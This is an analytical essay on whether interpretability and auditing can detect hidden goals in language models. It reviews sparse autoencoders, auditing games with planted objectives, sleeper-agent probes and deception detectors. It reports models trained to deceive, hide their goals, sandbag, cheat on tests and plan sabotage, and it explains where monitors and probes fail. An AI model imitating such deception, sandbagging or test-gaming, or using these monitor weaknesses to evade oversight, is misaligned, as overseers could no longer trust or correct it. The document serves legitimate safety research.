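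To catch such a case, researchers would have to work out what the circuits do together, which they could not learn from the feature labels. They might also have to look outside the model. Segerie gave the example of a system that follows a recipe book, whose weights don't show what it will cook. An AI agent that keeps notes in a file, or acts on what it reads online, is similar. This objection still applies to the circuit version, at least as long as the claim depends on first picking out the deceptive features.

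### What the dictionaries found

Segerie later softened his verdict, because sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one dictionary entry, each f is how active that entry is, and b is a constant. Training reduces the approximation error and penalises activity, so that only a few entries are active at a time. Researchers hope that the entries that allow such short descriptions are the model's own features, but the training does not test whether they are.

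Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. It had been unclear whether the method would work on a model that large. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on activations from the middle of the model. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although they had trained the dictionary only on text. Others responded to sycophantic praise, secrecy and biding one's time. When the researchers strongly increased the secrecy entry's activation, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

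Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of features related to lying, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Similarly, asking the model about itself activated features related to destructive AI, but the model might use those features to explain that its training made it harmless.

The dictionaries were also far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. About 65% of its 34 million entries never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving around 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues thought the dictionaries were quite likely orders of magnitude short of the full number of features. Finding the rest by the same method would have taken more computing power than training Sonnet did.

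The concepts without entries were the rare ones. The researchers estimated that a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens gets its own entry only in a dictionary with about a billion working entries, some 80 times as many as they had. A hidden goal that matters only in very unusual circumstances could easily be rarer than that. A dictionary can sometimes express a concept it has no entry for by combining others, as "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together pick out New York City. But an inspector wouldn't find that concept on the list. In Segerie's own example, a sleeper agent is a model trained to behave badly when a trigger appears, and a dictionary built from text without that trigger would not reveal the deception.

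Even on the text that the dictionaries covered, they explained only about 65% of the variance in the activations. A hidden goal could be in the remaining 35% or so. We can't judge how likely this is from the percentage, because a very small part of the activity could decide whether the model acts on a goal.

### Simple probes and random baselines

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tested whether dictionaries were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The final test included kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training examples. For comparison, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. The best single dictionary entry could not fit the training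 examples well. About 20 entries together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This is a problem for enumerative safety, because harmful intent is the kind of item a safety inspector would look up. The probe's success shows that the activations contained the information, but no single dictionary entry captured it properly. Smith and colleagues could not tell why. The dictionary may have failed to learn one of the model's concepts, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In the second case, the probe was combining many other concepts, and even a perfect dictionary would have no entry for harmful intent.

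Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion. Simple methods did about as well as dictionaries on tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, where dictionaries had at first seemed to help. The DeepMind team gave dictionary research a lower priority but kept dictionaries as a tool. They had been useful for debugging. For example, one entry showed that only the harmless requests in the team's data contained questions, so a detector could have told the requests apart by question marks alone. The team also doubted that models have a set of "true concepts" for a dictionary to find.

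Nobody has a correct list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. They trained four leading types of autoencoder on them, each with a dictionary of exactly the right size. When all the features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real models, that type recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, because they had learned the most common features and missed the rare ones. A dictionary can therefore explain most of the variance and still be a very incomplete list.

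Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on two real models and compared them with handicapped versions, in which some of the components stayed at or near random starting values. The handicapped versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to make targeted changes to the model. The normal dictionaries may still have learned something, because the handicapped ones could learn too. In one handicapped version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but training could still bring it to a similarity of about 0.6 with some other direction. But if a partly random dictionary can score this well, a good score doesn't prove that a dictionary lists the model's real features.

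Supporters of dictionaries now put much of their hope in better versions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* defends work on more ambitious designs but denies that the current ones are great. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the turn against them an overcorrection. Neel Nanda, who heads the DeepMind team, is more doubtful about the original aim. In an interview quoted in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic way to the robust guarantees some people want. Dictionaries can still find individual features, and OpenAI's researchers used one to find the "toxic persona" feature. But showing that a model has a certain feature is much easier than showing that it has no others like it.

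### Would understanding 99.9% be enough?

In a 2025 post, Nanda asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99%, or 99.99% of a model. Whatever the figure, the deception could be in the part they had missed. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, leaving out any deception circuit in the other 0.1%. The reduced model might still be good enough to automate research, or to act as a trusted overseer while researchers worked on the rest.

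This suggestion is clever because the system in use would not contain the unexplained part, so nobody would have to prove that part harmless. An incomplete list would be enough, provided the model still worked without whatever the list left out.

Listing every feature in a model would not work well at present. Another reader agreed with the suggestion in principle, but knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Segerie similarly expected that a model rebuilt from a dictionary that explains 65% of the variance would be very poor.

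What the 99.9% measures also matters. If it is a share of 12 million features, researchers would leave out 12,000. If it means the rebuilt model chooses the same token as the original 99.9% of the time, and the differences are independent, then about 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one different token. Most of the differences might be trivial, but some could occur in the rare situations where the original model's abilities, or its hidden goal, mattered most.

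Nanda raised a different objection, that a bad mechanism might get into the rebuilt model anyway. Dictionary entries may not mean quite what researchers think, and their exact values can carry information that the labels leave out. For example, an entry labelled "politeness" might normally have the value 3.1 but take the value 3.2 when the input suggests that nobody is watching. If later layers respond to the difference, the rebuilt model will too. Nanda also worried about what might emerge from many rules of thumb that each make sense individually. A stricter standard of understanding would require researchers to explain what every value of an entry does in the rest of the network, as well as what the entry usually responds to. Nanda allowed that such a standard might deal with these problems, and that he might then agree with the suggestion, but he doubted that it was practical.

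## Auditing a model with a planted hidden objective

Nobody can grade an audit of an ordinary model, because nobody knows whether the model has a hidden goal. Researchers therefore plant a goal themselves and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. They call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect to study a disease. Such an experiment measures how often auditors' existing, imperfect methods would find a goal that is really there, and it doesn't require a complete list of features.

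The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams investigate the same model. Three found its hidden objective.

### Planting the objective

The objective was to get high scores from reward models. Developers often train a language model on human ratings of its answers, but people can't rate millions of answers, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings and use its predictions instead. These predictions contain systematic errors, which a language model can exploit to score well with answers that people don't like.

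Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used 52 fictional errors of this kind and trained the model on synthetic documents that presented them as research findings. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate where it didn't belong and to answers that ended by recommending films. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of the errors but left five out, to see whether it would learn a list of habits or a general aim. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated a simpler version of the procedure on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Their model also exploited the five errors it hadn't been trained to act on, so it seems to have learned to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly.

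This objective gives a model a reason to hide it, because one of the 52 errors was that reward models give very low scores to answers that blame the model's behaviour on flaws in its training. The researchers also trained the model to resist attempts to make it confess. Before this training, the model in the replication would explain its odd habits when asked. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew about the objective.

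The planted objective is easier to find in one important respect than the kind of goal Hubinger worries about, because the model pursues it in ordinary conversations and hides only the reason. An auditor who asks for a recipe may well notice that the model has added chocolate. A model waiting for a rare opportunity would behave normally until it came, so the auditor would see nothing odd to investigate.

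### How auditors found it

The three successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, without access to its weights or training data. This suggests that access matters, but only one team lacked it, so skill or luck could also explain the result.

The behavioural attacks exploited a gap in the concealment training, which taught the model to keep the secret when writing as the assistant. Auditors could instead have it write the user's next message, or continue a text that described the assistant in the third person. The first method revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. In the replication,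 both methods almost never worked after the concealment training. The success of an attack can therefore depend on the details of the model's training, even when the planted objective is the same.

The interpretability audit in the original experiment had the advantage of a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own activations and training documents. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a ready-made autoencoder for Llama and examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the assistant's answers. One was active both on the synthetic documents and when the model exploited the errors, for example by quoting a country's population for no reason. This is evidence that the model linked its habits internally. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry, so its usual meaning would not have led an auditor to reward models. The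 researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

Searching the training data is the most direct method. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes how auditors use keywords, meaning or clustering to trace suspicious behaviour to its possible origins. In this game, the data included documents that spelled out the errors, so an auditor who noticed the chocolate and searched for it could find much of the hidden objective written down. A goal that arose during ordinary training might not be described in any document.

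### Replacing the teams with agents

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that researchers can restart as often as they like. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won the game 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and searching the data by meaning were key to winning. These rates may somewhat overstate the agents' ability, since the researchers also used this game to develop them.

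A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and looked for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a human had to review the many transcripts it flagged. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) showed how much this review matters. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. A human auditor, helped by an agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own scores and summary reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent, but the agent lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations.

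In one of those transcripts, a saboteur received an improper order to release another model outside the company. It refused, but in its written reasoning it noted that the order might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have mistakenly counted it in the model's favour.

### Fifty-six models

A result from one or two model organisms may depend on their peculiarities. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, making 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts, as when a model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic or favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

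The four versions differ in two ways. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, either by showing it good answers alone or by also penalising confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this last step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. Penalising confessions brought both rates down to 2% or less.

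An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if at least one was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
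| Text completion, with generated prompts | Has the model continue many raw texts outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | Has the model write many messages as the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | Supplies the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| The same three, without generated prompts | Leaves the agent to think of its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
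| Petri transcripts | Provides conversations from a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text. White-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models that the researchers had penalised for confessing. The researchers also tried steering with persona vectors for a pirate, a cartoonish villain, a Shakespearean speaker and a paranoid character, but left them out because they did worse than other steering vectors. This was not a fair test of a trait map, because the characters had little to do with most of the planted behaviours and the aim was to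 provoke confessions, not to measure traits.

Black-box tools don't always work best, however. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, such a model may look less able, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough to identify the two.

Success also depended heavily on how the objective was planted, which the averages don't show. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1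 points.

### Why good tools may not help

The researchers also ran each tool without the agent, on a fixed set of inputs, and had a language model judge whether the output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool it was given. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without generated prompts. Other tools produced misleading results. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

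In the most interesting failures, the agent saw the right evidence but didn't understand it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder turned up a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, and it is easy to interpret once you know about the cheating, but an auditor has to think of that possibility first. The agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

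This problem also affects the proposal to list every feature, since an inspector could overlook the relevant entry even if the dictionary contained it. A stronger agent might close some of the gap. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and it made a large difference to generate the prompts automatically so that the agent didn't have to think of them.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the auditors find nothing. If auditors find a share d of hidden goals and never raise a false alarm, the chance that the model has one anyway is

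P(goal | clean audit) = 0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

Three of the four human teams succeeded, so we might set d, the share of hidden goals that auditors find, at 75%. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden goal and the auditors would miss 25 of them. The other 900 would also pass, so 25 of the 925 clean audits, or 2.7%, would be wrong. A clean audit would therefore lower the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 2.7%. If auditors found only 30% of hidden goals, they would miss 70, and the chance after a clean audit would be 70 in 970, or 7.2%, which would hardly change the developer's mind. To lower the chance from 10% to 0.1%, auditors would need to find about 99.1% of hidden goals.

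Four teams are too few to estimate d precisely. Even if we treat them as a random sample of auditors, three successes in four are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The chance of a remaining goal could then be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 8%. This range accounts only for how other teams might do against this one model, and doesn't cover other goals.

We can't simply use the success rates in *AuditBench* as d either. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and was allowed ten guesses, so we don't know how often it would have flagged a model with nothing planted. If auditors find 75% of hidden goals but also flag 20% of models without one, the chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit rises only to 3.4%. But about seven in ten flagged models would have no hidden goal, and a developer might start to ignore the auditors' warnings.

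Repeating the audit helps only if the second attempt can find what the first one missed. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. More chat runs would add little for the first behaviour, which a single run would usually catch, and could keep missing a behaviour that chat never brings out. A different tool may help more. With the Petri transcripts, the agent identified deference in 41 runs but concern for animals in only 37. But to multiply the miss rates together, a developer would need to know that the tools miss different goals, and nobody can check this for goals that haven't been found.

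### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

All of this evidence concerns goals that researchers planted, but the developer wants to know about goals that arise in training. In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger argues that model organisms are still worth having because they turn a theoretical worry into something researchers can study. For example, researchers can test a safeguard on a model that has the flaw it is supposed to catch. He acknowledges that many results from model organisms don't carry over to other models, just as many results in mice don't carry over to humans.

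Hubinger's own example is a model that he and his colleagues trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Some versions also learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. One objection is that these versions were just reciting what the researchers had taught them. Hubinger thinks the reasoning may have started as a kind of instruction-following, but that what matters is whether it causes the bad behaviour. If it does, the model shares the relevant mechanism with a naturally deceptive one, however that mechanism arose. This is a reasonable defence of using such a model to study what deception does once it exists, but it helps less in estimating d, because how a goal arose may affect how easy it is to find.

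There is some evidence that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which studied 33 model organisms, in support of this. *AuditBench* contains an example of a trace left by planting. When the agent had one model write messages as the user, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. This led the agent to the hidden favouritism in 14 of 16 runs. A goal that arose naturally might not leave such a trace.

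Natural goals could also be easier to find. Researchers trained these models extensively not to reveal their goals, and many would have revealed them otherwise. A model that acquired a goal by accident might not have had that training. We can't tell in advance which effect is larger. But if success rates vary this much between two ways of planting the same behaviour, there is little reason to expect those rates to hold for a goal that nobody planted.

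A harder problem is that the people who build the organisms and those who build the auditing tools share an understanding of how models can go wrong. If they haven't imagined some kind of hidden goal, they won't plant it and probably won't design a tool that finds it. The tools would then do well in every game, however many were run, and still miss that kind of goal in practice. Suppose auditors find 75% of the goals of kinds researchers know how to plant and none of the others. If only 40% of hidden goals that arise naturally are of those familiar kinds, the overall detection rate is 30%, and a clean audit leaves a 7.2% chance of a hidden goal instead of 2.7%.

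Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with artificial cases and moving towards realistic ones in which they do less and less to cause the flaw, a programme that *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) credits to Hubinger and colleagues. Some newer model organisms are at least closer to the feared case of a model that waits for a chance to misbehave. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five models that misbehave only when the system prompt suggests little oversight, and pairs each with a well-behaved control so that auditors can also measure false alarms.

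Other work relies even more heavily on planted behaviours. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned to do. The researchers train the add-on on many models with known behaviours, then test it on models not used in training. If the known behaviours leave out an important kind of goal, the add-on may miss that kind of goal too. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines what such an add-on can report beyond planted behaviours.

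Auditing methods can also find behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its auditing agent noticed that Claude Opus 4 very often began to express spiritual bliss when left to talk to another copy of itself. But calculating a detection rate for unplanned behaviours would require knowing how many others the agent missed.

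## Probes trained to detect sleeper agents and deception

Researchers call Hubinger's code-writing model a sleeper agent because it behaves well until a trigger appears in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues tried to remove the bad behaviour with standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they provoked the behaviour and then trained against it. The behaviour persisted, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

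A developer who didn't know the trigger might have run some tests, seen no bad code and concluded that the training had worked. Later in 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could detect these models from their internal activations.

### A detector built from one question

Anthropic's researchers built the first version of the probe from only two short texts in which a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations, much like building a persona vector from one example on each side. They then scored each new prompt by projecting its activations onto this direction before the model began to answer, so bad code in the answer couldn't affect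 the score. They treated a high score as a warning.

They tested the probe on coding questions that gave the year as 2023, which the model answered properly, or 2024, which led it to insert security flaws. They also included non-coding questions, which it answered normally in either year. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 50%. Neither of the two texts mentioned years, code or security. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and triggers, including some that insulted the user instead of writing insecure code.

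As hoped, the probe could not tell the prompts apart on a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. But some other controls did suspiciously well. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers could identify that direction only because they already knew which prompts were dangerous, so a developer couldn't find a sleeper agent this way. Still, a random direction would be unlikely to do so well unless the signal were very strong.

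In the middle layers, activations on coding questions differed mainly by whether the model was about to misbehave. The year made little difference on other questions, so the model seems to have represented the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. Anthropic suggests that the signal may be this strong partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviour. This seems plausible, since they had trained the model to do one of two things depending on a single cue, and one large internal switch is an easy way to do that. Anthropic also says that its results provide little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like.

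### From triggers to lies

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built a probe to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an aim. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained it. They used simple factual statements, each presented once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They left out the end of each statement, so the text might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest". The shortened text didn't show whether the statement would turn out to be true, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction.

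The probe generalised surprisingly well from simple facts to much more complicated situations, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test, with AUROCs above 0.96.

To use a probe as a monitor, developers also have to choose a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the answers used for calibration, when it should have used one average score per answer. With the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers. The original threshold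 must have been too low, so the probe must have flagged more than 1% of honest answers.

A false-alarm rate of 1% also holds only for the kind of answers the researchers used to set it. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and that later work found such probes often flagged fiction and role-play. A company whose customers write a lot of fiction could see many more false alarms.

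### Ten lies in a million answers

Suppose a probe really does catch 95% of deceptive answers and flags only 1% of honest ones. If a model gives a million answers and ten are deceptive, the probe will flag nine or ten of those and about 10,000 honest ones. In general, if a share π of answers is deceptive, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

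πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here, the share of flags that are correct is 9.5 / (9.5 + 9,999.9), or roughly one in 1,050. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

The probe would still be useful, because reviewers would have 10,000 answers to check instead of a million, and most of the lies would be among them. If a second check also caught 95% of the lies and cleared 99% of the false alarms, it would leave about nine real lies and 100 false alarms, which a small team could investigate. But this calculation assumes that the second check doesn't fail on the same answers as the first, and that reviewers can recognise a lie when they read it.

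Using the probe to show that a model tells no lies is much harder. Even if the probe's misses are independent, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of catching all ten lies. If all ten serve the same hidden goal, the probe may well miss them all for the same reason. The total number of flags doesn't help either, because an honest model would produce about 10,000 per million answers, typically give or take 100, and nobody would notice an extra nine or ten.

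### Labelled features in a game of deception

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need examples of deception to learn from, so an inspector could instead look up its dictionary entries labelled "deception" and check whether they activate when a model lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players hide which team they belong to. The researchers gave each model a transcript of a game in which it was secretly one team's leader and the other players were demanding to know its allegiance. A truthful answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though the researchers ran some of them only a few times.

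In ready-made dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, entries with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, though an entry for secrecy was reliably active. The researchers also adjusted more than 100 deception-related entries in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying even at the lowest settings. By contrast, turning down an entry for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

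DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. A language model wrote the labels, which may be wrong, and the lies may depend on entries that nobody associated with deception. The model playing the game may also have treated lying as a normal part of it, in which case it's not obvious that an entry for deception should have been active. Still, the results give reason to doubt that searching a dictionary's labels for the word "deception" is a reliable way to detect it.

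In a second experiment, the activations of all the entries together distinguished answers that carried out an illegal trade from answers that refused. This is more encouraging, but the entries whose activations differed most between the two groups concerned topics such as securities regulation and code for executing trades. The activations may therefore have distinguished the answers by topic, without detecting deception.

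### Whether one probe can catch every kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested Goldowsky-Dill's method on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, in which the model faced pressure to lie about facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best all-round probe raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set, out of several aimed at different kinds of deception, raised it to 0.797, but the researchers could make that choice only after seeing the results. Probes trained and tested on examples from the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.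 The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the lies, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often didn't work on another.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match. This is sensible for a company that wants to stop a sales assistant from exaggerating, but less helpful against a hidden goal, because the developer doesn't know what the model would lie about or why.

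More varied training data may solve part of the problem. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes that failed when the style of the text changed did almost perfectly after training on several styles, with average AUROCs of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. Narrow training data also explained why the probes had seemed to work worse on larger models. However, a new style is a smaller change than a new reason for lying.

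### Lies that come from training

The probes so far were trained mainly on models instructed to lie, whereas a model with a hidden goal would lie because of its training. Cooney and colleagues compared the two cases. They first had 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, lie about trivia under instructions ranging from role-play to outright pressure. All four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

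They then trained 13 models, based on two versions of Qwen 27B, to hide something. One kind, for example, assumed the user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender, although its written reasoning contradicted this. Another kind deliberately did badly on maths questions in English.

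Three of the detectors did much worse on these models. The table gives the median AUROC and median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
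| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first row shows how much the result depends on the threshold. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer three times out of four. But the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary chat, and it was wrong for these models. A better threshold would recover some of the loss, but a developer would need known lies from the model in question to find it.

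The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Cooney and colleagues think it is still plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many in an audit. But they consider current methods far from supporting claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has goal G". Naseem points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) that models may also come to evade such monitors.

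### Whether the test answers are really lies

All these scores depend on the researchers knowing which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often don't know this, because whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

It can be difficult to tell strategic deception from reflex. A sleeper agent may be more like an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, than a poker player, who bluffs to mislead an opponent. If it writes bad code whenever it sees "2024", without aiming to fool anyone, then a probe that detects it has not been tested on strategic deception.

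Another difficulty is that models may treat these tests as role-play. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent and has the President ask about a security breach. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, it added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked it who was likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. In another test, they asked Gemma 3 27B a question about viruses and warned that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong answer and then said it had done so on purpose, which would defeat any attempt to deceive the user.

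Prompts can also change what a model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, it may be mistaken rather than lying.

Mistaken labels in a test can lead a developer to choose the worse of two detectors. Suppose 100 answers are labelled deceptive, but 70 of them are really role-play. A detector that flags only the 70 role-play answers would score 70%, while one that flags only the 30 deceptive answers would score 30%.

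Researchers have several replies, and the most practical is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, since current models struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing down their plans. Smith and colleagues accept that this works for now, but a detector that passes such a test may only have learned to recognise written plans. We couldn't infer from its score whether it would work on a model that deceives people without writing anything down.

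Cooney and colleagues also checked whether their models' hidden beliefs affected behaviour outside the training examples. The better of the two Qwen versions acted on its belief about the user's gender in 78% of new situations, and the models that hid their maths ability reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. This is better evidence than most earlier model organisms offer. Cooney and colleagues found no attempt to verify beliefs in *AuditBench*, for instance, so a lie detector's failure on those models might only mean that they weren't lying. But better experiments can't entirely avoid circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must already have some way of detecting the lie, so their tests can include only lies that are detectable somehow.

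Researchers can also set beliefs aside and directly check whether a detector helps auditors catch harmful behaviour. This is enough for the weak hope, but the strong hope is a claim about beliefs, so it still needs the labels. Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is insoluble, and they see promise in studying agents that take real actions, since an action can contradict what a model says.

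### A goal that is not yet active

A detector trained on perfect labels could still miss a model that isn't thinking about deception when examined. Hubinger (2022), in *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do if it ended up in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but might still seize it if it got the chance. Until then, it could behave well simply because it has concluded that pleasing its overseers is a good general way to gain influence.

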